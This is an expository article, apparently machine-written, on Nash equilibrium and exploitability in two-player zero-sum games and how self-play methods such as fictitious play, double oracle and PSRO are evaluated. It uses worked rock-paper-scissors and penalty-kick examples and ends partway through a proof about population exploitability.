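# Zero exploitability and Nash equilibrium in self-play training for zero-sum games

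## Zero-sum games, best responses and self-play

In a two-player zero-sum game, whatever one player wins, the other loses. Chess, Go, two-player poker and penalty kicks are examples. Engineers often train programs for such games by self-play, in which a program plays against itself, its earlier versions or a mixture of them, and improves from the results. Researchers judge the resulting strategies using two ideas from game theory. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies that are best responses to each other. Exploitability is the sum of what each player could gain by switching to a best response to the other's strategy.

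### Payoffs, strategies and best responses

In rock-paper-scissors, suppose a win scores 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. The matrix below gives the row player's payoff for each pair of throws. The column player's payoff is the negative of this, so one number per cell is enough.

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| **Paper** | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| **Scissors** | −1 | 1 | 0 |

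A pure strategy is a complete plan of play, which here means a throw. In chess, it means an instruction for every position in which the player might have to move. The number of such plans is enormous, and the tree of possible games already has 421 nodes after one move by each side (Forgó, 2004, *John von Neumann's Contribution to Modern Game Theory*). In principle, chess can still be written as a matrix, with a row for each of White's plans and a column for each of Black's. Games with dice or shuffled cards also fit this form, because each cell can hold the average result over all the rolls or deals. Hidden cards restrict which plans are possible, because a player must act the same way in situations that look the same to them. A group of such situations is called an information set.

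A mixed strategy is a random choice among pure strategies, made before the game starts. Write the row player's probabilities as a list $x$, the column player's as $y$ and the matrix as $A$. The row player's expected payoff is then

$$x^\top A y = \sum_{i,j} x_i A_{ij} y_j,$$

which is the average of the cells, each weighted by the chance that the two players land on it.

A best response is a strategy that earns the most possible against a fixed opponent strategy. Suppose the opponent throws rock, paper and scissors with probabilities $r$, $p$ and $s$. Rock then earns $s - p$ on average, paper earns $r - s$, and scissors earns $p - r$. Against someone who throws rock half the time and the other two a quarter each, paper earns 1/4, rock earns 0 and scissors loses 1/4, so paper is the best response. Randomising cannot beat it, because an average of several payoffs is never larger than the largest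 of them. For the same reason, a mixed strategy is a best response only if every pure strategy it uses is one. *Non-Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1951) uses this fact as a test for equilibrium. There can be many best responses. For example, every strategy earns 0 against an opponent who throws each option a third of the time, so every strategy is a best response.

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies, each a best response to the other. The only equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors has both players choosing uniformly at random, as Farina (2024) notes in the lecture *Setting and equilibria*. This follows from the three expressions above. They add up to zero, so one of them must be positive unless all three are zero, which happens only when $r = p = s$. So if a player doesn't choose each throw with probability 1/3, the opponent has a throw that wins on average. But neither player can win on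 average at an equilibrium, because the loser could switch to the uniform strategy and get 0. Both players must therefore play uniformly, so no pair of pure strategies is an equilibrium.

### The minimax theorem

John von Neumann built the theory of two-player games on the question of what a player can guarantee, whatever the opponent does, and he answered it in *Zur Theorie der Gesellschaftsspiele* (1928).

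In some zero-sum games, neither player needs to randomize. In Forgó's two-by-two example, the row player receives 1 or 2 in the top row and 3 or 4 in the bottom row. Playing the bottom row guarantees the row player at least 3, and playing the left column guarantees that the column player loses no more than 3. Because these guarantees are equal, neither player can gain by switching strategy alone.

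In rock-paper-scissors they don't meet. A row player who must commit to a pure strategy can be sure only of −1, since the worst case for any throw is the one that beats it. By the same reasoning the column player can be sure only of paying no more than 1. Forgó also gives a penalty-kick game with less symmetric numbers, invented but not unrealistic. These are goals per ten kicks:

| | Keeper right | Keeper middle | Keeper left |
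|---|---|---|---|
| **Kick right** | 5 | 8 | 9 |
| **Kick middle** | 8 | 3 | 8 |
| **Kick left** | 9 | 8 | 5 |

A kicker who always aims right, or always left, scores at least 5 goals in ten kicks, and a keeper who always stays in the middle concedes at most 8. Pure strategies don't determine the result between these bounds, because a player who knows the other's pure strategy can take advantage of it.

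Von Neumann's solution was to let the players choose probabilities instead of plans. *John von Neumann's Conception of the Minimax Theorem* (Kjeldsen, 2001) describes his setup, in which each player fills an urn with numbered strategies in chosen proportions, draws one, and plays it. Randomising helps because an opponent who knows a player's mixed strategy (the proportions) still doesn't know the draw, whereas an opponent who has worked out a pure strategy can answer it exactly.

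In the penalty game, suppose the kicker aims right with probability 5/12, middle with 1/6 and left with 5/12. If the keeper dives right, the expected number of goals in ten penalties is 5 × 5/12 + 8 × 1/6 + 9 × 5/12, or about 7.17. The keeper's other two choices give the same result. The table is symmetric, so a keeper who uses the same three probabilities concedes about 7.17 on average whatever the kicker does. The kicker's and keeper's guarantees are now equal, which closes the gap between 5 and 8.

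Von Neumann proved that it closes in every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many pure strategies:

$$\max_x \min_y \; x^\top A y \;=\; \min_y \max_x \; x^\top A y \;=\; v.$$

On the left, the row player picks $x$ first and the column player responds in the way that is worst for the row player. In the middle, the column player commits first. The left side can never exceed the middle, because choosing after seeing the other player's choice is an advantage. Von Neumann proved that this advantage disappears with mixed strategies. The number $v$ is the value of the game. The row player can guarantee an expected payoff of at least $v$, and the column player can keep it to at most $v$. The value of rock-paper-scissors is 0.

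The French mathematician Émile Borel had studied mixed strategies earlier in the 1920s and tried to prove the equality, but failed. According to Forgó, he doubted that it held in general.

### Nash's theorem, and what zero-sum games add to it

John Nash proved a more general theorem 22 years later. His *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* (1950) showed that every finite game has at least one equilibrium in mixed strategies, for any number of players and whether or not the payoffs sum to zero. The proof pairs each combination of strategies with the set of all combinations that are best responses to it. A theorem of Shizuo Kakutani's then ensures that some combination belongs to its own set, which makes it an equilibrium.

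Nash remarked that, for two-player zero-sum games, the existence of an equilibrium and the minimax theorem are equivalent. If $(x^*, y^*)$ is an equilibrium, the column player cannot gain by deviating. Since the column player's gains are the row player's losses, $x^*$ guarantees the row player at least $x^{*\top} A y^*$ against every opponent. By the same argument, $y^*$ never concedes more than that amount, so $x^{*\top} A y^*$ is the value of the game. Conversely, if a row strategy guarantees $v$ and a column strategy concedes at most $v$, the row player earns exactly $v$ when the two are played against each other. Neither player can do better by switching, so the two strategies form an equilibrium.

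All equilibria of a two-player zero-sum game give the same payoffs. Equilibrium strategies are also interchangeable, so if the two players choose theirs from different equilibria, the resulting pair is still an equilibrium. Neither property holds for games in general.

A small example in Nash's 1951 paper shows how badly this can fail outside zero-sum games. Each of two players picks one of two options. If they match, both earn 1, and if they don't, both lose 10. Matching on the first option is an equilibrium, and so is matching on the second. In a third equilibrium, both toss a fair coin and each expects to lose 4.5. If one player plays for the first equilibrium and the other for the second, both lose 10, even though each is playing an equilibrium strategy.

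Nash's proof shows that an equilibrium exists but doesn't give a method for finding one. For a two-player zero-sum game whose matrix fits in a computer, finding one is routine. The row player looks for probabilities $x$ and the largest number $v$ such that the expected payoff against every column is at least $v$. These constraints are linear, so the problem can be solved with standard linear programming, the method Forgó used for the penalty game. The matrices for games like chess and poker are too large to write down, so people use training instead.

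### Three forms of self-play

Self-play normally relies on reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts its strategy by trial and error to raise its score. The forms of self-play differ mainly in which opponents the program faces. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes these forms as different rules for drawing opponents from the strategies that training has produced so far.

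The simplest rule trains each new version against the latest one. It works well in what Zhang and colleagues call transitive games, where if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. Rock-paper-scissors is not transitive. If the learner starts from rock and finds an exact best response each time, it learns paper, then scissors, then rock again, and repeats this cycle indefinitely. Each version always beats the one before it, so a trainer who tracks only that win rate would see what looks like perfect progress while the program repeats the same three strategies.

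The learner can instead face all of its earlier versions, each drawn with equal probability. The idea goes back to fictitious play, a procedure George Brown published in 1951 in which each player best-responds to the opponent's record of past choices. In rock-paper-scissors, once the record holds one rock and one paper, paper earns 1/2 on average and scissors earns 0. The learner therefore picks paper again at the third step, whereas a learner facing only its latest version would move on to scissors. With one rock and two papers in the record, paper and scissors tie at 1/3. The throws still keep changing, and if anything settles, it is the average over the record. Other versions of the rule draw only from recent opponents, or favour those the learner tends to lose to.

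**Against a mixture of a population.** Equal weights ignore how strong the old strategies are. A more elaborate rule treats the strategies that training has produced so far, called the population, as the moves of a smaller game. The trainer fills in a payoff matrix by playing the members against one another, solves it for an equilibrium, and trains the next strategy against that equilibrium mixture. Double oracle does this with exact best responses, and PSRO (policy-space response oracles) replaces them with responses learned by reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues trace double oracle through rock-paper-scissors. The population starts with rock, and the best response is paper. When the population is rock and paper, the equilibrium is for both players to throw paper, so the next addition is scissors. With all three throws in the population, the equilibrium is to play each a third of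 the time, as in the full game.

### Why trainers want an equilibrium

Developers rarely know which opponents a trained program will face, and its win rate against versions of itself is weak evidence of how it will do against an unfamiliar style. An equilibrium strategy of a two-player zero-sum game avoids this problem because it earns, on average, at least the value of the game against every opponent, including one who has studied it closely. If the game favours one seat, the program can alternate seats between games. Its average payoff is then at least $v$ in one seat and at least $-v$ in the other, so it does not lose on average across the two. Equilibrium strategies are interchangeable, so it doesn't matter which equilibrium the training found.

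Kjeldsen mentions that critics have called the minimax solution too defensive. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, the uniform strategy earns 0 on average against someone who always throws rock, while paper earns 1. An equilibrium player does not lose to strong opponents on average, but may win less against weak ones than a player who adapts to them. Planning for the worst case still makes sense in a zero-sum game, because the opponent gains exactly what the player loses. In other games, Farina observes, it can be too conservative, because it assumes that the other players will hurt themselves just to harm the player.

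When a trainer ends a run with exploitability at or near zero and announces an equilibrium, the conclusion rests on several claims that each need their own argument. Does an equilibrium always have zero exploitability? Does zero exploitability always mean that the strategies form an equilibrium, and does the answer change if the trainer measured a population instead of a single pair? Does the end of training imply either zero exploitability or an equilibrium?

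Self-play training may not end at a Nash equilibrium. In *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics*, Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023) proved that no rule for adjusting strategies over time can meet a short list of minimal requirements and still lead to Nash equilibrium in every game. Their result concerns games in general, so it does not exclude a rule that succeeds in all two-player zero-sum games. But some rules do fail in zero-sum games. In rock-paper-scissors, a learner that always plays a best response to its latest copy cycles from rock to paper to scissors and never reaches equilibrium.

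## Zero exploitability for a pair of strategies

A pair of strategies has zero exploitability if and only if it is a Nash equilibrium. The proof is short and works for almost any game. Trainers also want each strategy in the pair to be safe against every opponent. This stronger property holds only because the game has two players and is zero-sum.

### The proof in both directions

Suppose the row player uses $x$ and the column player uses $y$, so that the row player earns $x^\top A y$ on average. If the column player sticks to $y$, the most the row player could gain by switching is

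$$g_1(x,y) = \max_{x'} \, x'^\top A y \;-\; x^\top A y.$$

The column player pays what the row player receives, and so gains by pushing that payoff down:

$$g_2(x,y) = x^\top A y \;-\; \min_{y'} \, x^\top A y'.$$

Exploitability is the sum $E(x,y) = g_1(x,y) + g_2(x,y)$. Lanctot et al. (2017) introduced PSRO in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, where they call this sum NashConv and interpret it as a distance from equilibrium.

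If the kicker in Forgó's penalty game always aims right and the keeper always stays in the middle, the kicker scores 8 goals out of 10. Aiming left would also score 8 and aiming at the middle only 3, so the kicker's gain is 0. The keeper would concede only 5 by diving right, so the keeper's gain is 3. The pair's exploitability is therefore 3.

Neither gain can be negative. The maximum in $g_1$ runs over all the row player's strategies, including $x$, so it is at least $x^\top A y$. Likewise, the minimum in $g_2$ runs over all the column player's strategies, including $y$, so it is at most $x^\top A y$.

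Now suppose that $(x, y)$ is an equilibrium. Then $x$ is a best response to $y$, so the maximum in $g_1$ equals $x^\top A y$ and $g_1 = 0$. Likewise, $y$ is a best response to $x$, so $g_2 = 0$ and the exploitability is zero.

For the converse, suppose that $E(x,y) = 0$. Since $g_1$ and $g_2$ are both at least zero and add up to zero, each must be zero. Because $g_1 = 0$, no row strategy earns more against $y$ than $x$ does, so $x$ is a best response to $y$. Likewise, $y$ is a best response to $x$ because $g_2 = 0$, so the pair is an equilibrium by definition. Both gains must be zero for this to hold. In the penalty example, the kicker has nothing to gain, but the pair is not an equilibrium because the keeper does.

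This argument does not depend on the payoffs adding up to zero or on there being only two players. Ganzfried (2026), in *Projected Exploitability Descent for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games*, states the same equivalence for any number of players. The argument does require the maximum and minimum to run over every strategy in the game. If a tester looks for improvements on rock against rock but tries only rock and scissors, they find no gain, and the pair looks like an equilibrium. Abe and Kaneko (2021), in *Off-Policy Exploitability-Evaluation in Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games*, face this problem when they estimate exploitability from records of past play. They search within a chosen class of strategies and note that they cannot calculate the true exploitability if the class leaves out the best responses.

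### The formula for zero-sum games

In a zero-sum game the payoff $x^\top A y$ appears in the two gains with opposite signs, so it drops out of the sum:

$$E(x,y) = \max_i \,(Ay)_i \;-\; \min_j \,(x^\top A)_j.$$

Here $(Ay)_i$ is the row player's payoff from pure strategy $i$ against $y$, and $(x^\top A)_j$ is the row player's payoff from $x$ against the pure column strategy $j$. Only pure strategies need checking, since randomising never beats the best pure response. For a matrix that fits in memory, the calculation takes two matrix-vector multiplications and a search for the largest entry of $Ay$ and the smallest entry of $x^\top A$. In the penalty example it gives 8 − 5 = 3 again, since 8 is the most that any kick scores against a keeper who stays in the middle, and 5 is the worst result for a kicker who always aims right.

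*Last-Iterate Convergence with Full and Noisy Feedback in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Abe, Ariu and colleagues, 2023) uses this shorter formula as its definition. Work on optimisation often calls it the duality gap, as *When and Why is Optimistic Multiplicative Weights Slow?* (2026) does. The formula requires only the two best-response payoffs, but the payoff of $x$ against $y$ can serve as a check if it is available. *RSD-Poker* (2026) keeps all three numbers for Leduc poker, a small six-card benchmark game, so that readers can check that they are consistent.

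The formula needs a correction when the two payoffs add up to a constant $k$ other than zero. For example, if chess players score 1 for a win and 1/2 for a draw, their scores add up to 1. *OpenSpiel* (Lanctot, Lockhart and colleagues, 2019), which describes a software library for research on games, subtracts $k$ from the sum of the best-response payoffs. Without this correction, two perfect chess players would appear to have an exploitability of 1.

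Because the product $x^\top A y$ cancels, exploitability is the largest of several linear functions of $y$ minus the smallest of several linear functions of $x$, which makes it convex, or bowl-shaped. If no small change to a pair lowers its exploitability, the exploitability is already zero. But Ganzfried describes exploitability as nonconvex in games with more players, so a method that goes downhill can get stuck above zero there.

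### One strategy on its own

A trained program will meet opponents other than the one it trained with, so it makes sense to measure one strategy at a time. The natural yardstick is the value of the game, $v$. The exploitability of a single strategy is how far its worst case falls short of the value:

$$e_1(x) = v - \min_j \,(x^\top A)_j, \qquad e_2(y) = \max_i \,(Ay)_i - v.$$

*Anticipatory Fictitious Play* (Cloud, Wang and Kerr, 2022) defines exploitability this way. Adding the two shortfalls cancels $v$ and leaves the pair's exploitability, so $E(x,y) = e_1(x) + e_2(y)$, as Abe and Kaneko also give. In the penalty game, the value is about 7.17. The kicker who always aims right is guaranteed only 5, a shortfall of about 2.17. The keeper who always stays in the middle may concede 8, a shortfall of about 0.83. The pair's exploitability is therefore 3.

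The gains in this example were 0 and 3, so the gains and shortfalls divide the same total differently. A player has a positive gain if they could profit by switching now, and a positive shortfall if their own strategy is weak. For example, suppose a uniform player of rock-paper-scissors meets someone who always throws rock. The uniform player has a gain of 1, from switching to paper, but a shortfall of 0. The rock player has a gain of 0, since every throw earns 0 against uniform play, but a shortfall of 1.

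A single strategy has zero exploitability exactly when it belongs to some equilibrium. No shortfall can be negative, because no strategy guarantees its player better than the value. An equilibrium strategy guarantees exactly the value, so its shortfall is zero. Conversely, suppose that $e_1(x) = 0$. By von Neumann's theorem, some column strategy $y^*$ never concedes more than $v$, so $e_2(y^*) = 0$. The exploitability of $(x, y^*)$ is then zero, so the pair is an equilibrium.

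Unlike the proof for pairs, this proof needs the minimax theorem. Both shortfalls use the same $v$, which is valid only because the two players' best guarantees are equal. As the lecture notes *Zero Sum Games* (Rubinstein, 2005) make explicit, equilibrium strategies always give the best possible guarantee, but strategies with the best possible guarantee form an equilibrium only if the two guarantees are equal.

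The two players' guarantees don't meet in matching pennies if the players can't randomise. Each player shows heads or tails, and the row player wins 1 if the coins match and loses 1 if they don't. The row player can guarantee only −1, and the column player can guarantee only that they lose no more than 1. Always showing heads guarantees as much as always showing tails, but it isn't part of any equilibrium because the game has none without randomising. Every pair of strategies then has exploitability 2, which is the gap between −1 and 1. In general, the lowest exploitability any pair can reach equals the gap between the two guarantees. Von Neumann's theorem is therefore equivalent to saying that, with mixed strategies, some pair has zero exploitability.

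Equilibria are therefore interchangeable. If $(x_1, y_1)$ and $(x_2, y_2)$ are both equilibria, all four strategies have zero shortfall, so $E(x_1, y_2) = e_1(x_1) + e_2(y_2) = 0$ and $(x_1, y_2)$ is an equilibrium too. For example, suppose rock-paper-scissors had a fourth throw, stone, which does exactly what rock does and draws against it. Players could divide their third of the time on rock between rock and stone however they like, so the game would have infinitely many equilibria. The two players could choose different splits and still be in equilibrium.

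For this reason, Cloud and colleagues can call one player's strategy a "Nash strategy" in a two-player zero-sum game, and a trainer can produce the two players' strategies in separate runs. In other games, such as Nash's matching example, an equilibrium is a property of the whole combination of strategies.

### Conventions that give different numbers

Papers use the word exploitability for several different quantities. Lanctot and colleagues (2017) and Abe and colleagues use it for the sum of the gains. The 2019 description of OpenSpiel divides the sum by the number of players, which gives the average gain. *RSD-Poker* and *Domain-Independent Game Abstraction using Word Embedding Techniques* (2026) also use the average. Ganzfried uses the largest gain, and Cloud and colleagues use the shortfall of one strategy. If both players always throw rock, each could gain 1 by switching to paper, so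 the sum is 2 and the other three quantities are 1. For other pairs of strategies, those three can also differ from one another.

| Quantity | Rock against rock | Uniform against rock | Rock against paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the gains (Lanctot and colleagues, 2017) | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Average gain (Lanctot and colleagues, 2019) | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Largest gain (Ganzfried) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Shortfall of each strategy (Cloud and colleagues) | 1 and 1 | 0 and 1 | 1 and 1 |

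Ganzfried describes exploitability in two ways that give different values for rock against paper. The first, for a two-player pair, is the larger of the two shortfalls, which here is 1. The second, which extends the idea to more players, is the largest gain any player could make by switching strategies. Here that is 2, because the rock player loses 1 and could win 1 by switching to scissors.

All the quantities that describe a pair are zero for the same pairs, so the choice among them doesn't affect the claim about equilibrium. It matters a lot when comparing two training runs, because the sum is twice the average and a reader who overlooks this can mistake the difference for progress. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in OpenSpiel* (2021), which aimed to reproduce published results, found that some papers reported the sum and others the average. Some of the poker results were also in thousandths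 of a blind (a forced bet) per hand. The paper reported the average throughout.

### When exploitability is small but not zero

Training rarely reaches exactly zero exploitability, so it helps to know what a small value implies. An $\epsilon$-equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain more than $\epsilon$ by switching. If exploitability, the sum of the two gains, is at most $\epsilon$, the pair is an $\epsilon$-equilibrium, because neither gain can be negative. Conversely, *A survey on algorithms for Nash equilibria in finite normal-form games* (2023) notes that an $\epsilon$-equilibrium can have exploitability of up to $2\epsilon$. For example, if both players always throw rock in rock-paper-scissors, each can gain 1 by switching, so $\epsilon$ is 1 and exploitability is 2. If a paper reports the average of the two gains instead of the sum, a value of $\epsilon$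 implies only that each gain is at most $2\epsilon$. Abe and colleagues also define an $\epsilon$-equilibrium differently, requiring the sum of the gains to be at most $\epsilon$.

If the two shortfalls sum to 0.01, each strategy's worst case is within 0.01 of the value. The payoff between the two strategies is also within 0.01 of the value, because both lie between what $x$ guarantees and the most that $y$ can concede, and those limits are 0.01 apart.

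Outside zero-sum games, an approximate equilibrium can have payoffs far from those of a true one, according to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024). Suppose the row player chooses A or B and the column player chooses C or D. Both earn 100 at (A, C) and nothing at (A, D). At (B, C) the row player earns 1 and the column player 2, and at (B, D) each earns 1. The only equilibrium is (A, C). But at (B, D) the row player can't gain by switching and the column player can gain only 1, so (B, D) is a 1-equilibrium in which each player earns 1 instead of 100.

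**Distance between strategies.** In a zero-sum game, a small exploitability means that the payoffs are close to their equilibrium values, but the strategies may still be far from equilibrium. In matching pennies with a stake of 0.001 instead of 1, the only equilibrium is for both players to show heads half the time. If both always show heads, the column player could gain 0.002 by switching to tails, and the row player could gain nothing. The exploitability is therefore 0.002, even though both strategies are as far from equilibrium as possible.

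Rescaling by the stake would show that 0.002 is large in this game, since it is twice the stake and no pair could do worse. Rescaling doesn't always help, however, because a low average can hide any mistake in a situation that rarely comes up. Suppose a referee draws a number from 1 to 1,000 at random and announces it. On a 1 the players play matching pennies for a stake of 1, and on any other number they play rock-paper-scissors for the same stake. Two players who play rock-paper-scissors uniformly at random but always show heads in matching pennies again have exploitability 0.002, even though the stakes are now ordinary and their play in matching pennies is as exploitable as possible.

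*A Continuation Method for Nash Equilibria in Structured Games* (2011) points out that an $\epsilon$-equilibrium need not be near any exact equilibrium. In a fixed game, however, a pair of strategies with small enough exploitability must be close to an equilibrium. *The complexity of approximating a trembling hand perfect equilibrium* (2014) proves a version of this for a stricter kind of equilibrium, and a similar argument works for Nash equilibria. For any distance $d > 0$, the set of pairs at least $d$ from every equilibrium is closed and bounded. Exploitability is continuous and positive on this set, so it has a positive minimum there. Any pair with exploitability below that minimum is therefore less than $d$ from some equilibrium.

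However, the threshold depends on the game. *Convergence of log(1/ε) for Gradient-Based Algorithms in Zero-Sum Games* (2024) shows that, for payoff matrices that satisfy a non-degeneracy condition, a strategy's shortfall is at least some constant times its distance from equilibrium. In matching pennies with stake $s$, a player who shows heads with probability $p$ has a shortfall of $2s\,|p - \tfrac12|$, so the constant shrinks with the stake. A trainer who can't solve the game usually doesn't know the constant, and so can't convert a measured exploitability into a distance from equilibrium.

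Players can also blunder occasionally and still have low exploitability. Suppose rock-paper-scissors has an extra throw that loses 100 against any ordinary throw, and a player chooses it once in 10,000 games and otherwise plays uniformly among the ordinary throws. Against a uniform opponent, this player loses 0.01 per game on average, so the pair is a 0.01-equilibrium. The survey of equilibrium algorithms describes a stronger requirement, the well-supported $\epsilon$-equilibrium, in which every pure strategy that a player uses must be within $\epsilon$ of a best response. The pair fails this requirement because the extra throw is 100 worse than a best response.

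### Three players

With three players, zero exploitability still means equilibrium, but a player who uses an equilibrium strategy is no longer safe. In one game, three players each choose heads or tails. If all three match, nobody wins anything. Otherwise the odd one out loses 2 and the other two gain 1 each, so the payoffs add up to zero. Ge, Wang and colleagues (2024) study this game with payoffs half as large in *Securing Equal Share*, and credit von Neumann and Morgenstern with using it to show how different three-player games are from two-player games.

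Suppose all three toss fair coins. A player who shows heads gets 0 when both others show heads, −2 when both show tails, and +1 when they split. These outcomes have probabilities 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, so the average payoff is 0. Tails also averages 0 by symmetry, so all three players have zero gain from switching and are in equilibrium.

If the other two players always show heads, the player who tosses a coin matches them half the time and loses 2 the other half. That player loses an average of 1 per game, and each of the others gains an average of 1/2. The equilibrium condition only rules out a profitable change by one player, and here two players changed at once.

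In a two-player zero-sum game this can't happen, because the one opponent gains everything the player loses. With three players, the other two can split what one player loses.

The minimax equality fails as well. A player who shows heads with probability $r$ earns $-2(1-r)$ on average if the other two always show heads, and $-2r$ if they always show tails. One of these is always −1 or lower, so no strategy guarantees more than −1. But if the other two must commit to their probabilities first, and they show heads independently with probabilities $p$ and $q$, then heads earns $3(p+q) - 4pq - 2$ on average and tails earns $(p+q) - 4pq$. Since $4pq$ is never more than $(p+q)^2$, heads earns at least 0 whenever $p+q \geq 1$, and tails earns at least 0 whenever $p+q \leq 1$. So a player who moves last can always get at least 0, while a player who moves first can guarantee only −1. The game therefore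 has no single value against which to measure the shortfall of one strategy.

Equilibria also stop being interchangeable. All three players showing heads is an equilibrium, and so is all three showing tails, but a player who shows heads while the other two show tails loses 2 every game. Ge and colleagues argue that self-play from scratch can't avoid this, because a learner that trains only against copies of itself cannot find out which equilibrium its opponents use. They propose a more modest goal, an equal share of the total payoff, which in this game means an average of 0. In the worst case, a learner can achieve even this only if all the opponents use the same strategy and adapt slowly, and the learner models how they play.

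Researchers still report exploitability for games with several players. Ganzfried tested training methods on a three-player version of Kuhn poker, a very simple form of poker, with a deck of five cards. Reducing the sum of the gains each player could make by switching strategy alone brought the largest gain down to 0.0016, whereas reducing the largest gain directly brought it down only to 0.0236. These figures don't limit what a player could lose if the other two switched together.

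## Zero exploitability for a population of strategies

Double oracle and PSRO produce a population of strategies for each player, so a trainer must decide which strategies to test when reporting exploitability. Population exploitability is the lowest exploitability of any pair of mixtures, one over each player's population. It is zero if and only if some such pair is a Nash equilibrium. Even then, the mixture a trainer plays may be exploitable, because the usual way of choosing it ignores strategies outside the populations.

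### Members, restricted equilibria and best mixtures

A player with a population of strategies can play one member, or draw a member at random before the game and play it to the end. The policy hull is the set of all mixed strategies the player can make this way. For a population of rock and paper, it contains every mix of the two and no strategy that ever throws scissors.

A trainer could test pairs of individual strategies, one from each player's population. They could also test the restricted equilibrium, which is a Nash equilibrium of the game in which both players may use only their populations. Or they could look for the pair of mixtures, one over each population, with the lowest exploitability. In each case, a deviating player may use any strategy in the full game.

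Suppose both populations in rock-paper-scissors start with rock, then gain paper, then scissors, as they do under double oracle. The exploitabilities are:

| Both populations | Any pair of members | Restricted equilibrium | Best mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Rock, paper | 2 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Rock, paper, scissors | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Every member of the population is equally exploitable, because each throw loses 1 to the throw that beats it. With rock and paper, the restricted equilibrium is paper against paper, and either player could gain 1 by switching to scissors. The best mixture of rock and paper is less exploitable. A player who throws paper with probability $q$ and rock otherwise earns $q$ against rock, $q-1$ against paper and $1-2q$ against scissors. The worst of these is highest when the last two are equal, at $q = 2/3$, where the player loses 1/3 on average to paper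 or scissors. Each player then has a shortfall of 1/3, and the pair's exploitability is 2/3. The restricted equilibrium's exploitability is 2, the same as with rock alone, so a trainer who tracked only that equilibrium would think that adding paper had achieved nothing.

The restricted equilibrium can become more exploitable as the populations grow. *Anytime PSRO for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (McAleer, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with three strategies. The second beats the first by 1, the third beats the second by 2, and the first and third draw. If both players have only the first strategy, each could gain 1 by switching to the second, so the exploitability is 2. Double oracle then adds the second strategy, and the restricted equilibrium uses only that one because it beats the first. Each player could now gain 2 by switching to the third, so the exploitability rises to 4.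 The least exploitable mixture of the first two strategies plays the first with probability 2/3 and the second with probability 1/3. No reply earns more than 2/3 against it, so its exploitability is 4/3. Trainers usually stop PSRO early in large games, and a run that stopped here would return a more exploitable pair than it started with.

The choice of mixture can also distort comparisons between training methods. *Evaluating Strategy Exploration in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (Wang, Ma and Wellman, 2021) describes a game in which strategy 3 beats strategy 1 by 3, and strategy 2 beats strategy 3 by 2 and strategy 1 by 0.1. Starting from strategy 1, double oracle and a version of fictitious play both add strategy 3, so their populations are identical. Fictitious play still looks better, because its equal mixture has an exploitability of 3, while double oracle's restricted equilibrium,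 which is strategy 3 alone, has an exploitability of 4. The best mixture of the two strategies has an exploitability of about 2.45, whichever method found them. Fictitious play then finds no new strategy, because strategy 3 is also the best response to the equal mixture. Double oracle goes on to find strategy 2, which beats both of the others.

Wang and colleagues found this flaw in several published comparisons, because they scored each method by its own choice of mixture. They recommend judging every method by the same measure, ideally by the best mixture.

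### Defining population exploitability

Write $P$ and $Q$ for the row and column players' populations, and $H(P)$ and $H(Q)$ for their policy hulls. Population exploitability is

$$\mathrm{PE}(P,Q) = \min_{x \in H(P),\; y \in H(Q)} E(x,y) = \min_{x \in H(P)} e_1(x) + \min_{y \in H(Q)} e_2(y).$$

The second equality holds because a pair's exploitability is the sum of the two players' shortfalls, and each shortfall depends on only one player's strategy. We can therefore find each player's best mixture without knowing the other's.

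The idea has had several names. Wang and colleagues call the best mixture the minimum-regret constrained profile, a term they take from a 2010 paper by Patrick Jordan and colleagues. Liu, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Unifying Behavioral and Response Diversity for Open-ended Learning in Zero-sum Games*, introduced population effectivity, which measures one player's population at a time. It is the highest average payoff that any mixture of the population can guarantee:

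$$\max_{x \in H(P)} \min_j \,(x^\top A)_j.$$

Subtracting the effectivity from the value of the game gives the amount by which the player's best mixture falls short of that value. Higher effectivity is better, unlike exploitability, which should be low.

Liu and colleagues illustrate the need for a separate score for each player with a game of rock-paper-scissors in which the row player has all three throws and the column player has only rock. The restricted equilibrium is paper against rock, and each player's strategy has a shortfall of 1, which makes the two populations look equally weak. But the row player could have mixed all three throws equally, a strategy no opponent can exploit. The row player's effectivity is therefore 0, the best possible, while the column player's is −1. The population exploitability is 1, all of it from the column player.

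The term population exploitability comes from *Policy Space Diversity for Non-Transitive Games* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2023). The paper considers a game in which one player can use any strategy while the opponent is restricted to mixtures of a population, and takes the game's value to the unrestricted player. It then swaps the roles and defines population exploitability as half the sum of the two values. If both populations contain only rock and paper, the unrestricted player earns 1/3 each time, so the sum is 2/3 and the population exploitability is 1/3. *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler definition, the lowest exploitability of any mixture of the population, again halved. The worked examples in this section use the full sum.

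If the payoffs of every member against every strategy in the full game are known, each player's best mixture can be found by solving one matrix game, as Liu and colleagues point out. Linear programming can do this. The search is convex in two-player zero-sum games, although Wang and colleagues describe it as non-convex, which is true of games in general. Obtaining the payoffs is the hard part. The restricted equilibrium requires only the members' results against one another, while the best mixture also requires their results against strategies that training hasn't found.

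### Why zero means that the hulls contain an equilibrium

Yao and colleagues prove in Proposition 3.2 that population exploitability is zero if and only if the policy hulls contain a Nash equilibrium. The proof uses four simpler properties, which are easy to check from the formula above.

Population exploitability is never negative, because no shortfall is negative. Enlarging the hulls never raises it, because the minimum over a larger set can't be higher. If each population has a single member, population exploitability equals the exploitability of that pair, because the hulls contain nothing else. Some pair in the hulls always attains the minimum, because the hull of a finite population is closed and bounded and shortfalls vary continuously with the mixtures.

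Now suppose the hulls contain an equilibrium $(x^*, y^*)$. An equilibrium has zero exploitability, and exploitability can't be negative, so the lowest exploitability in the hulls is zero.

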